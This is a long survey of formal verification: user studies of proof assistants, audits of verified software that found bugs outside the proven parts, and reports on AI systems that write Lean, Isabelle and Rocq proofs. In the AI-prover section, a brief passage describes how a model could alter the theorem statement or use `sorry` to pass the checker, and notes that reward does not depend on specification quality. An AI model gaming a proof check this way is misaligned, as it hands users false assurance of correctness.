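In one study, seven intermediate and expert HOL users were asked to prove a theorem about lists. The theorem is that a property holds of all lists if it holds of the empty list and of every one-element list, and if, whenever it holds of two lists, it also holds of the two joined together. The proof is a short induction, since every non-empty list is a one-element list joined to a shorter one. The users thought aloud while they worked, then went back through their steps and named what on the screen had guided each one.

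| User | Months of experience | Recent use of HOL | Interactions with HOL | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | very frequent | 13 | 7:36 |
| 2 | 12 | very frequent | 37 | 10:44 |
| 3 | 7 | very frequent | 50 | 19:25 |
| 4 | 120 | frequent | 30 | 10:32 |
| 5 | 108 | frequent | 38 | 33:15 |
| 6 | 96 | frequent | 40 | 30:32 |
| 7 | 24 | none | 72 | 61:25, unfinished |

Users 1 to 3 averaged about 13 minutes. Users 4 to 6 had far more experience, between eight and ten years, but used HOL less at the time and averaged about 25 minutes. Groups of three are too small to prove much, but the recordings suggest a reason. The less frequent users spent time working out how to write a syntactically correct tactic, and whether a theorem they wanted was loaded or existed at all. Users 2 and 3 tried more steps than users 4 to 6 but still took less time on average, because they could quickly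 try a guess in HOL and read the result.

The results gave limited support to the new interfaces. Some of these drew the whole proof as a tree, but users said earlier goals guided only 12% of their steps, compared with 79% for the current goal. Nobody made more than one error in taking a formula apart, the task that pointing with a mouse was meant to make easier. Aitken and colleagues warned that larger proofs might be different.

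### Watching people at their own work

To study real projects, Talia Ringer and three colleagues later built REPLica, a tool that records how users interact with Coq. They used it to follow Coq users for a month and presented the tool in 2020.

In *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025) observed 30 people for about an hour each, half of them using Lean and half Rocq (the new name of Coq). Participants worked on their own projects and answered questions as they went. The researchers steered them towards writing proofs, so the study shows less about how people write definitions and specifications.

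For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most of the 30 used automated verifiers such as Dafny, and 15 used interactive provers. The interviewees answered open questions, such as which parts of verification take the most time. A count such as "twelve of 29" therefore means that 12 people raised a point, and the other 17 may well have agreed with it.

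### Finding the lemma or the invariant

If a user tries to verify the division program with only r ≥ 0 as the invariant, the prover stops at the exit condition with the goal x = q·y + r and no assumption that mentions q. The invariant is too weak, but the user can see from the unproved goal what is missing.

Proof assistant users often discover which lemmas they need while writing a proof. Shi and colleagues saw 15 of 30 participants notice in the middle of a proof that they needed another lemma, and some copied parts of its statement from the goal on the screen. One Rocq user deliberately wrote an ugly proof to find out which lemmas it would need.

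Users often have to change the statement they are trying to prove. Fourteen of the 30 found within the hour that they had to do this. Two of them noticed because the first case of an induction had turned into the goal "False", which nobody can prove. Another spent half an hour rewriting one lemma's statement and returning to the proof to see how far each version got. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts using the verification languages F\* and Verus, says that more than 75% of the proof attempts in the month of recordings of Coq users required people to rewrite their original definitions or specifications. It also reports a similar pattern among its own experts.

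In the interviews, 12 of 29 people named the proof itself, including the choice of a strategy, as one of the hardest parts. Only two mentioned loop invariants. Brugger and colleagues were surprised that the specification was the bottleneck in some projects. Five people said it was hard to make the specification strong enough to be worth proving but still provable. For division, the specification x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0 is easy to prove but worthless, because a program that does no division satisfies it.

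### Finding out why an attempt failed

A verifier may reject the preservation condition of the division program for at least three reasons:

- The programmer forgot the line r := r − y. The condition is false and the program is wrong.
- The programmer chose the invariant q ≤ x. The program is right, but the invariant is too weak.
- The program and the invariant are both right, but the solver didn't manage to multiply out (q + 1)·y.

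The user may see the same message in all three cases. One interviewee described this as a common source of frustration, because it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the tool, the solver or the software. Ten of the 29 interviewees wanted counterexamples or already found them useful. In the first case above, a counterexample is enough to show the fault. With x = 17 and y = 5, the first pass leaves q = 1 and r = 17, and 1·5 + 17 is 22, not 17. In the second case, the user has to interpret the counterexample. The solver might return q = 17 and r = 17, which satisfies q ≤ x but breaks it on the next pass. The program never reaches that state, and the user has to realise this before looking for the fault in the invariant.

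Users of interactive provers can't always understand the goal on the screen. Beckert, Grebing and Böhl (2014), in *How to Put Usability into Focus*, held group discussions with five users of Isabelle and seven of KeY, an interactive system for verifying programs. A typical weakness they identified was that users lost track after an automatic step. The prover applied many rules without showing which, and left a goal that no longer resembled the last one the user had seen. Some users switched to a separate text editor to make sense of it. The study was mainly meant to test group discussions as a method, and the paper doesn't report how many people made each complaint.

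Error messages can also point to the wrong place. A Rocq user in the study by Shi and colleagues named only two of three assumptions. Rocq accepted this line and then rejected a later one that used none of the names. Of the 30 participants, 11 complained about an error message while the researchers watched.

The people who build provers may not notice such problems. For *A Cognitive Dimensions view of the differences between designers and users*, Kadoda (2000) sent a questionnaire to designers and users of 27 provers. The response rate was 63%, but most of the answers came from developers. She then sent the questionnaire to whichever side had not answered, usually the users, and ended up with answers from both a designer and a user for three provers, HOL, CADiZ and ProofPower. HOL's designer said that it gives feedback on the progress of a proof, but its user disagreed. All three users also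 disagreed with their designers' claim that one can sketch a proof in the system. With one user per prover, some of these disagreements may come from users not knowing about a feature, though a feature doesn't help users who don't know it exists. Kadoda suspected that such a small response might be "as good as it gets", since possibly more provers were unused than in active use.

### Finding what the library already contains

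Somebody has usually already proved the simple facts that a proof needs, but the user has to find them. One Lean user spent 15 minutes looking for a lemma with several search tools, concluded that Lean's mathematical library didn't have it, and then submitted it.

Shi and colleagues describe in detail how users search for lemmas. Users guess a lemma's name from the library's naming conventions, which fails if they write "iff" where the name has "of". They also search by the shape of the statement. For one Rocq user, a search for the word Permutation would have listed the right lemma 36th. After the user added a pattern for one-element lists, the lemma came first of eight results. Other searches fail because the library words the same idea differently. One user searched for "range" in a file that contained the lemma, but the lemma described the range by an inequality. Lean users can also search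 in ordinary English. One searched for "power of sum" and got results about power sets, which are sets of subsets.

### Restating a goal in the form the tool wants

People who know the next step in a proof may still be unable to express it in a form the prover accepts. Shi and colleagues saw this happen to 18 of their 30 participants. A Rocq user had to prove an equation whose sides differed only in that one had n − 0 where the other had n. The user needed four attempts to write a command that replaces n − 0 by n, because the first three had the wrong types or used a tactic that could not do it. The user then had to prove that n = n − 0, which took five more attempts, until an arithmetic tactic worked. The episode lasted little more than a minute, but such episodes add up. Another Rocq user estimated that they spent half their time finding out why Rocq would not do something obvious.

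The same problem can arise with the division program. Its postcondition is x = q·y + r, and a library might state the lemma needed as q·y + r = x. These are mathematically the same equation, but a pattern search can miss the lemma because the sides are swapped, as one participant complained.

Expressions that look identical can differ. A Rocq user had a goal and a lemma that both read "t1 && t2", but could not apply the lemma to the goal. Rocq had turned true-or-false values into logical statements in two incompatible ways, and the notation hid the difference.

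Larger arguments may need restating too. A Lean user was following a textbook proof that used induction on the absolute difference of two numbers. Most readers would accept this quickly, but in Lean the user had to state and prove a special induction principle before using it.

### Repairing proofs after a change

Adding y > 0 to the invariant in the division proof, as a strict proof of termination requires, changes all three verification conditions. A proof script that refers to r ≥ 0 as "the second assumption" will break if y > 0 now comes second, even though the argument is the same.

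Users try to prepare for this. One participant in the study by Shi and colleagues ended each small part of a proof with a command that fails if anything is left to prove. Without it, a broken part might go unnoticed until an unrelated line much further down failed.

Automation protects proofs from some changes but makes them more vulnerable to others. One Lean user's proof gave the simplifier an explicit list of lemmas to use, and it failed, probably because one of the lemmas had been renamed. The user fixed it by deleting the list and letting the simplifier choose the lemmas. Another Lean user added an explicit list to an unrestricted simplification in the middle of a proof, because a future version of the simplifier might leave a different goal there and break the rest of the proof.

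Twelve of the 29 interviewees raised proof maintenance. Brugger and colleagues conclude that verification works best on code that rarely changes. They also recommend starting it early in a project, when code changes most, and acknowledge that the two pieces of advice conflict.

### Proofs that fail for no good reason

Sometimes a proof breaks after a change that should not matter. Verification researchers call this proof instability, and it mainly affects tools that rely on SMT solvers.

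Small changes can make a proof fail because of the way solvers handle "for all". Suppose a list a is sorted in increasing order, so that a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every position i. The solver can't try every i, so it follows a rule of thumb, such as trying each i for which a[i] already appears in the problem. If a[3] appears, the solver adds a[3] ≤ a[4]. Now a[4] appears as well, so it adds a[4] ≤ a[5], and it can go on like this indefinitely. It needs only the first two of these facts to prove a[3] ≤ a[5]. But a real condition contains many "for all" statements that take up the solver's time, and the order in which it pursues them can depend on the order of the assumptions or even on the names of the variables. If a programmer renames a variable or adds an unrelated assumption, the solver may run out of time before it reaches the useful facts, even though the condition is still true. An update to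 the solver can have the same effect.

Eight of the 29 interviewees complained about instability. One said that a slight change to a definition made "random proofs" fail in the project's automatic checks. Eight also named "for all" statements and the choice of instances as a basic difficulty, and four blamed slow proofs on products of variables, such as q·y in the division program. These counts of people don't measure what share of proofs is unstable. To measure that, somebody has to take conditions that a solver can prove, rename and reorder their parts, and count the versions that fail.

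Users usually give the solver less to work with by hiding definitions that a proof doesn't need or moving part of the proof into a separate lemma. One interviewee said that an overloaded solver can't even prove that one plus one equals two. Reducing the solver's load this way brings back some of the manual work it was supposed to save, and the user has to guess which facts it will need. Ten of the 29 interviewees wanted more automation, while nine complained that automated verifiers were black boxes.

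### From 1995 to 2025

In 1995 the less frequent HOL users lost time on tactic syntax and on finding theorems. Many of the 30 people whom Shi and colleagues watched had the same problems. Stuart Aitken and Tom Melham later compared typical errors in Isabelle and HOL and, according to Beckert and colleagues, asked for better search. Rocq and Lean users now have several search tools, but they still lose time when the library's wording differs from theirs. Ringer and colleagues wrote in their survey that debugging tools for proof assistants were "few and far between", and Brugger and colleagues still found debugging support unsatisfactory in 2025.

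Complaints about slow and unpredictable solvers are new. Sixteen of the 29 interviewees worried about speed, and one found waiting more than 30 seconds for feedback "unbearable". In the 1995 experiment, people chose the steps themselves, so they had little hidden search to complain about. The growing concern with maintenance may partly reflect how the studies were done, since someone who proves one theorem in an experiment never has to repair the proof a year later.

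These studies included very few beginners. Aitken and colleagues had none, and the two group discussions had one each. Four of the 30 people Shi and colleagues studied had less than a year's experience, but they too had serious projects of their own, since the researchers excluded students doing homework. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 were developers of tools they used, and the only interview the researchers left out of the analysis was with someone who lacked experience of this kind of verification. Twelve of the remaining 29 said the tools are hard to learn, but they were remembering their own beginnings or describing other people's. One Rocq user told Shi and colleagues that getting beyond the novice stage would have been much harder without experienced colleagues in the same building. The studies were unlikely to recruit people who had tried a prover without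 such help and given up.

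## Audits of verified software: what the proofs left out

How much a proof guarantees about a program depends on the trusted base, which includes the specification, the model of the machine, the unverified code around the program, and the prover. Several researchers have looked for faults in verified systems and found some, almost all of them outside the part that the proof covered.

### Viper, a chip sold as proved

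Viper was a microprocessor from the 1980s, designed by W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw at a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence. They intended it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. To make it easier to reason about, they gave it few instructions and no interrupts in the usual sense. Avra Cohn worked on its proof in HOL at Cambridge from early 1986 to late 1987. Advertisements for the finished chips appeared before she began the more detailed half of the proof.

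One advertisement promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. Another claimed this for the design down to the logic gates. In 1989 Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, set out what she had proved:

| Description of Viper | What it contains | What Cohn proved |
|---|---|---|
| top-level specification | the effect of each instruction on memory and visible registers | (the standard for the others) |
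| major state model | the sequence of events that carries out each instruction | it agrees with the specification |
| block model | the instruction decoder, arithmetic unit, memory and their connections | what each instruction does in it, but not that this agrees with the specification |
| gate-level design | the circuit | nothing |

The proof about the major state model was complete, but Cohn wrote that it "does not actually ensure very much". The model and the specification use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof does not cover how Viper adds or compares numbers. It would still hold if the unit computed 2 + 2 as 5. The block model includes the arithmetic, but for practical reasons Cohn did not complete the comparison with the specification. Working out the model's behaviour took several million basic inferences. Pygott had checked the gates by an unusual kind of simulation,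 but as far as Cohn knew, nobody had proved anything about them. She wrote that one could call the advertisement about the gates a false claim.

The work also uncovered minor errors in the specification and in the major state model. The chips did not seem to have these errors, probably because the manufacturers worked from different documents, which shows how loosely the proof was connected to the chips. When Cohn translated the block diagram into logic, she mistakenly swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the wrong description and noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

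### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler is easier to audit from outside because anyone can run it. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If two compiled versions print 7 and the third prints 9, the third compiler is probably wrong, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

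Csmith's compiler tests work only if every program it generates has a single meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as signed integer overflow, and correct compilers may treat these differently. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding undefined behaviour.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly. CompCert, the compiler that Leroy verified in Coq, was no exception. One program returned the value of

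```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Leroy's team later extended the verified part to cover such conversions between number types.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field that holds numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, so CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The proof still held because it relied on the model rather than the real processor. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction.

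Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimising passes after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. This result is more informative than the often quoted totals of 79 bugs for GCC and 202 for LLVM, because most of the testing effort went into those two compilers. The tests did not cover all of C, since the programs Csmith generated contained no floating-point numbers, recursion, strings or function pointers. According to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith later found missing cases in CompCert's back end that made it stop with an internal error. These don't contradict Leroy's theorem, which allows compilation to fail.

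### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, which its developers verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which theirs verified in Coq. For more than eight months they read code and specifications, tested the servers with duplicated messages and failing disks, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

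| | Interface to unverified software | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The interface code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Its bugs are ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking for line breaks inside them, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Chapar's servers depended on a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang.

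One of the 11 is harder to classify. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server ran out of stack memory while collecting the missing entries. Coq had generated this function from verified code. The function is proved to compute the right list, but the proof doesn't cover how much memory it needs.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that servers use to reach agreement, although Fonseca and colleagues specifically looked for bugs there. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, since the widely used systems are larger and have far more users. But the proofs seem to have helped with the protocols, which are notoriously difficult to implement. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, because a programmer's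 mistake makes a verified component fail only if a fault in the specification or the verifier also lets that mistake through.

### Programs whose proofs an AI system wrote

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and its proofs in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data below one gigabyte and decompressing the result gives the original data back. On its own, this would also be true of two functions that leave the data unchanged. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes its author's April 2026 test, in which another AI agent attacked the code after all theorems and documentation had been removed. In about 19 hours the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on manipulated input.

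An audit found no memory errors in the Lean code of lean-zip, but it did find two bugs. One was in the part that reads ZIP file headers, which had no proofs. If a header gave a file size of several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. The runtime reserves 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. If n = 2^64 − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reads the file into a 23-byte space and can overwrite the memory after it. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this.

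Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without any theorems, so it is hard to say how much of the good result is due to the proofs. A search for crashes would also miss a function that returns the wrong data without crashing.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions, but the software still contained real defects. The standard for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, computes each key from four values in the order K, H, X and session identifier, but the agent had swapped H and X. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, succeeded, but the first encrypted message was unreadable. In another module, standard test values exposed an encoding routine that was correct for the smallest version of an encryption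 scheme but wrong for the larger ones.

For both modules, the verifier had proved only that the program has no runtime errors, such as reading outside an array. Nobody had stated the order of the four values as a property to prove. These cases are therefore weak evidence about proofs of functional correctness, but a reader could easily mistake "all conditions proved" for such a proof.

### When the specification is too weak

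IronFleet's specification was more ambitious, but it still did not require the server to recognise repeated requests. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, receives no answer and sends the request again, the counter should go up by 1, not 2. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the verifier accepted the altered program. IronFleet's developers added a comment to the code, but replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They had meant the specification to express linearizability, roughly that the servers together behave like one machine handling one request at a time, and in their understanding this does not include ignoring repeats.

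Fonseca and colleagues automated the method with a tool that randomly disables parts of a program and reports any version that still passes verification. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to find a version without the check for repeats in one function, and 8,015 in another.

A specification can also be too strong. *Vero* (2026), a set of 43 verification tasks for AI agents, includes an audit in which agents try to prove that a specification is false or impossible to meet. During development, the audit exposed 38 defects in nine of the tasks. In one task, three specifications had to hold for any way of comparing two keys, even an inconsistent one, so no program could satisfy them. Defects like this become visible when the proof fails, but a specification that is too weak can go unnoticed because it makes the proof easier.

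AI systems often write specifications that fail an audit. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test in which language models repair real software and prove the repair correct, audited the models' specifications. It rejected between a third and a half of them when writing the specification was a separate task, and close to two thirds when the model had to do everything itself.

### When the machine differs from its model

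CompCert's missing 16-bit limit is one case of a wrong machine model. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel* (2026) reports another. A team using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching, found a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor on which their proof relied. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 itself.

The hardware can also do things that the model leaves out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems about the seL4 microkernel apply. Besides assumptions about the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code, it requires that devices able to write directly to memory be absent or well behaved, since they could overwrite the microkernel. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4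 team writes that it knows this is false, because the model does not include time.

Time matters because processors keep recently used data in a fast memory called a cache. A program can measure how long a read takes and find out whether the data was in the cache. The Spectre attacks, which researchers published in January 2018, combine this with speculative execution, the habit of modern processors of guessing what comes next and running ahead. Take a program that reads entry i of an array only if i is within bounds, and then uses the result to choose an entry of a second array:

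1. The attacker supplies an i that is out of bounds, and the processor wrongly guesses that the check will succeed.
2. It reads a secret byte from beyond the array, say 42, and loads entry 42 of the second array into the cache.
3. It notices the wrong guess and discards the results, but entry 42 stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times reads of the second array and finds that entry 42 is the fast one.

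Under the rules of C, the program never read the secret, so a proof that it stays within bounds is still true. An attack of this kind on a system running seL4 would not refute any of seL4's theorems either. The theorem about secrets covers storage channels inside the microkernel, and anyone who needs protection against timing attacks has to get it another way.

### When the prover is wrong

IronFleet's three tool bugs show how a verifier can approve any program without making a faulty inference. The package that its developers distributed combined a 64-bit version of the solver Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed on starting. Dafny then printed that it had found zero errors, followed by a second message that the prover had crashed. The program that managed the process stopped reading after the first message, so it reported success for every program, including one that asserted "false".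 Separately, if a user interrupted Dafny on Linux or macOS, it reported that the files were verified.

Solvers can also give wrong answers. To prove a verification condition, a solver shows that its negation is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make the negation true. When a formula is satisfiable, the solver can produce values that anyone can check, but an "unsatisfiable" answer has no such values. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports defects in five solvers, including cases in which Z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable", and in three programs meant to check solvers' proofs, including the widely used drat-trim.

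The remedy is to make the solver write down a proof and to check it with a program so simple that one can verify it too. One of Philipp's examples has four clauses that cannot all be true:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The solver's proof adds two lines. Line 5 is "x", with the hint "1, 2". To verify it, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, and clause 2 fails. Line 6 is the contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". By line 5, x is true, so clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails. Because the hints list the clauses to use at each step, the checker never has to search for them. Older proof formats omit the hints, so their checkers have to be more complicated.

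Philipp had AI agents write two checkers for most of his proof formats, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, each with a proof that it accepts only correct certificates. The checkers accepted proofs for all 3,726 solver queries that arose in verifying 20 Rust packages. In an earlier version of the Rust checker, however, verification did not cover the final step, where the program reports its result. Swapping the commands for "accept" and "reject" there produced a program that still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected.

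Interactive provers such as HOL and Isabelle have always used a small kernel for the same reason, and most proof assistants can also export proofs for a separate checker. Cohn suggested in 1989 that laboratories agree on a common format so that they could check each other's proofs. The seL4 team considers a wrong verdict from Isabelle very unlikely and advises people who worry about the proof to worry about the other assumptions. But the team also uses Z3 and another solver for the step from C to machine code, and concedes that these do not offer the same assurance.

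### Two old objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that proofs could not do for programs what they do for mathematics. Mathematicians rarely write out every logical step. They come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes a passage that lists "enough internalization, enough transformation, enough generalization, enough use, and enough connection". Proofs about programs are long and tedious, and nobody wants to read them or build on them, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought such proofs would never earn this kind of trust.

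The usual reply is that a machine can check the steps without lapses of attention. Human readers are also less reliable than the objection suggests. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The audits support this reply as far as the steps are concerned. Hardly anyone has read the tens of thousands of lines of proof behind CompCert, yet tests using six years of processor time found no errors in its verified passes.

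But the objection holds for specifications, which no machine can compare with what people want. Somebody found Cohn's swapped lines by looking at the description again. IronFleet's developers and its auditors disagreed about what a standard term means, and they could settle that only by talking. Running the SSH program against OpenSSH also resembles the use that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind, since it checks one team's reading of the standard against another's.

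James Fetzer argued in 1988 that the promise of verification is logically impossible to fulfill. A proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine, which follows its rules by definition, but we can learn only from experience whether a physical machine follows them. Fetzer added that using a program to verify programs raises the question "How do we verify the verifiers?", which leads to an endless regress.

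People who do verification have mostly accepted the first point. Cohn wrote that one can reason logically about descriptions of a chip or an intention, but not about the chip or intention itself. She took this as an argument for better models and more research, not against verification. The seL4 team replies that a proof reduces what one has to trust from thousands of lines of code to a short list of assumptions, which people can examine by other means.

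Fetzer was right that a proof covers only the model, as Spectre shows. But his argument applies equally to every verified program, so it can't explain why some parts of these systems had many bugs and others none. Most of the faults in the audits were in software or written descriptions rather than in the physical machine, and a further proof could have covered many of them. CompCert's developers added such a proof for the front end, and the seL4 team added one for the step from C to machine code.

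Every checker must itself be trusted or checked, but this chain can be kept short. Even with all his checkers, Philipp still trusts Isabelle's kernel, two compilers, the front end of the Rust verifier, some code that reads input files, and a person's judgement that the specifications match what he meant.

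## AI systems that write proofs: tests and project reports

The author of a proof doesn't have to be reliable, because a small kernel checks the proof. Milner's design protected LCF and HOL from mistakes in their users' own tactics, and it also protects against a language model that makes up lemmas. In an AI prover, a language model writes the proof script and a conventional prover, usually Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, checks it. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an advantage over ordinary AI-written code, because the proof assistant rejects a nonsensical proof script before it can do unnoticed damage.

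### Propose, check, repair

The model receives a goal and writes one or more lines of proof script. The prover runs them and returns a new goal, an error message, or confirmation that the proof is complete. If the proof is unfinished, the model uses this output in its next attempt. In 2023, Baldur already wrote whole Isabelle proofs at once and could use the error message to try again.

In some systems a conventional program runs the search and asks the model only for suggestions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built one for Isabelle. It works in rounds:

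1. The program picks the most promising goal it has reached so far and asks the model for possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step. If Isabelle rejects one, the program tries to repair it, either by combining the lemmas the model named with a more common tactic or by swapping a lemma for a similar one that exists.
3. Two tools, QuickCheck and Nitpick, look for counterexamples to the new goals. The program discards any goal that has one.
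4. The program ranks the remaining goals by how probable the model considered the steps that led to them.

If the search fails, Sledgehammer makes a last attempt.

The third step would help with the loop that adds n, n − 1 and so on to a running total s, where T(n, s) is the final total. A model might suggest replacing the 0 in 2·T(n, 0) = n·(n+1) with the variable s before starting the induction. The new goal, 2·T(n, s) = n·(n+1), is false for n = 0 and s = 1, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. A tool that tries small numbers finds this counterexample quickly, so the program spends no more time on the goal.

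To rank goals, the program in effect multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the steps leading to each one. A goal reached by two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.2, so the program explores it before a goal reached by one step with a probability of 0.15.

ProofCoder, the system that Afonso and colleagues built for Rocq, leaves these decisions to the model. The model can replay the script up to any line and see the goal at that point, look up definitions and lemmas, read the source file, and rewrite the script from any line onwards. Before each action, it writes down its aim and a possible explanation of what went wrong.

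One of their examples is a verification condition about an array in a C program. There are two assumptions: every entry before position i fits into a 32-bit integer, and so does the entry at position i. The goal is that the entry at any position j ≤ i fits too. ProofCoder first applied the first assumption to j. Rocq then asked for a proof of j < i, which does not follow from j ≤ i, so ProofCoder went back and treated j < i and j = i separately. The case j < i was now easy. In the other case the goal was

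−2,147,483,648 ≤ entry ≤ 2,147,483,647,

while the assumption said only `is_sint32(entry)`. ProofCoder looked up `is_sint32` and found that its definition has "< 2,147,483,648" at the upper end. For whole numbers this means the same, and a tactic for arithmetic finished the proof.

An earlier system, AutoRocq, found the same two cases, but it did not replace `is_sint32` with its definition and kept rewriting the expression for the array's address until its budget ran out. Many of the people Shi and colleagues watched had this trouble too, when they knew the next step but not how to write it in a form the prover would accept.

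The prover protects only against a wrong proof of the statement it receives. A model could still alter the statement or use a command such as `sorry`, which makes Isabelle temporarily accept a goal without a proof. ProofCoder therefore runs in an environment where the model cannot edit the theorem, and tests of AI provers usually count only scripts without such placeholders.

### Training on what the prover accepts

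Existing proofs are an obvious source of training data. He and his colleagues replayed them in Isabelle and recorded the goal before every step, so a five-step proof gave five examples of what a person did next. They recorded the goals because a model learns little from the scripts alone. A typical line in the seL4 proof names two tactics and a lemma, and its effect depends on a goal that does not appear in the script.

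Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model on proof steps paired with English explanations. To get the explanations, they gave a language model about 200,000 recorded steps from seL4, with the goals before and after each one, and had it explain what each step was for. The trained model, AutoReal-Prover, writes a whole proof without checking it in Isabelle along the way and explains each step. Isabelle checks the steps but not the explanations, so a valid proof can come with a wrong explanation.

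Cade Metz of the *New York Times* describes how AI systems also get better at writing Lean through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model tries many problems, and the training makes whatever led to accepted proofs more likely next time. Provers suit this method because they check every attempt automatically. But the model gets the same reward whether the specification it proves is good or worthless.

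### Proving parts of seL4 again

Researchers now test AI provers on the seL4 microkernel, whose original proof took 11 person-years. They take a theorem from the project, remove the human proof and ask the system for a new one.

The first results were poor. On the FVEL benchmark, two small, specially trained language models proved only 88 of 1,077 theorems, according to He and colleagues. On another benchmark, Selene, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4's best result was 27.06% of 340 selected theorems. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4's success rate on Selene was only 20%, and nearly 40% of the benchmark's theorems have one-line human proofs.

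In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that their model AutoReal-Prover had proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%). The theorems came from files that the seL4 project designates as important, and the researchers did not filter them for difficulty. The model also proved 243 of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects in Isabelle's public archive. With 7 billion parameters, it is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Zhang and colleagues kept the test proofs out of their own training data, but seL4's proofs have been public for years, and the general model they started from may have been trained on some of them.

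A month later, He and colleagues reported a success rate of up to 77.6% on seL4 theorems from FVEL, again with small models they had trained for the task. Sledgehammer alone did much worse. They also had people and the system work on proofs together, and estimated that this saved the experts an average of 71.1% of their proof-writing effort.

General-purpose models had trouble with the project's conventions. He and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem about swapping the contents of two capability slots. It states that if no reference in the microkernel's memory points to something that no longer exists, none will after the swap. The human proof has three steps and relies on `wp`, a tactic that works backwards through a program, much as the substitution rule does for the division loop. Both models identified the theorem as coming from seL4, but they misused `wp` and cited lemmas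 that do not exist. Several rounds of error messages did not help. The test covered only one theorem, and both models predate those that produced the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

The 77.6% doesn't measure how much of the work on seL4 an AI system could have done. The researchers supplied the statement of every theorem, and Zhang and colleagues also supplied the relevant definitions and lemmas. Most of the labour on seL4 went into finding more than 150 invariants and changing them until every operation preserved them, and people had already done this before the tests began. The tests also count a one-line lemma as much as a long one.

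### Verification conditions from C programs

Afonso and colleagues tested ProofCoder in November 2026 on 280 lemmas. Of these, 200 are verification conditions from C programs in a collection used for competitions, and the team chose the longest ones. The other 80 concern functions of the Linux kernel, such as `memmove` and `strcpy`, which copy data. The programs already had their specifications and invariants, and the lemmas were fixed.

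ProofCoder's best configuration proved 60% of the lemmas at about half the cost of AutoRocq, which proved 47%. When the researchers stopped the model from writing down its reasoning between steps, it proved fewer lemmas, cost more, and went back to an earlier line four to six times as often. Writing a whole proof at once and writing it one tactic at a time worked about equally well.

The highest possible score may be below 100%. Nobody had proofs for the 200 conditions from the competition programs, so some may be false, as two of the NASA conditions were. Earlier systems had solved 88 of the 200.

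| Test | Theorems | Proved |
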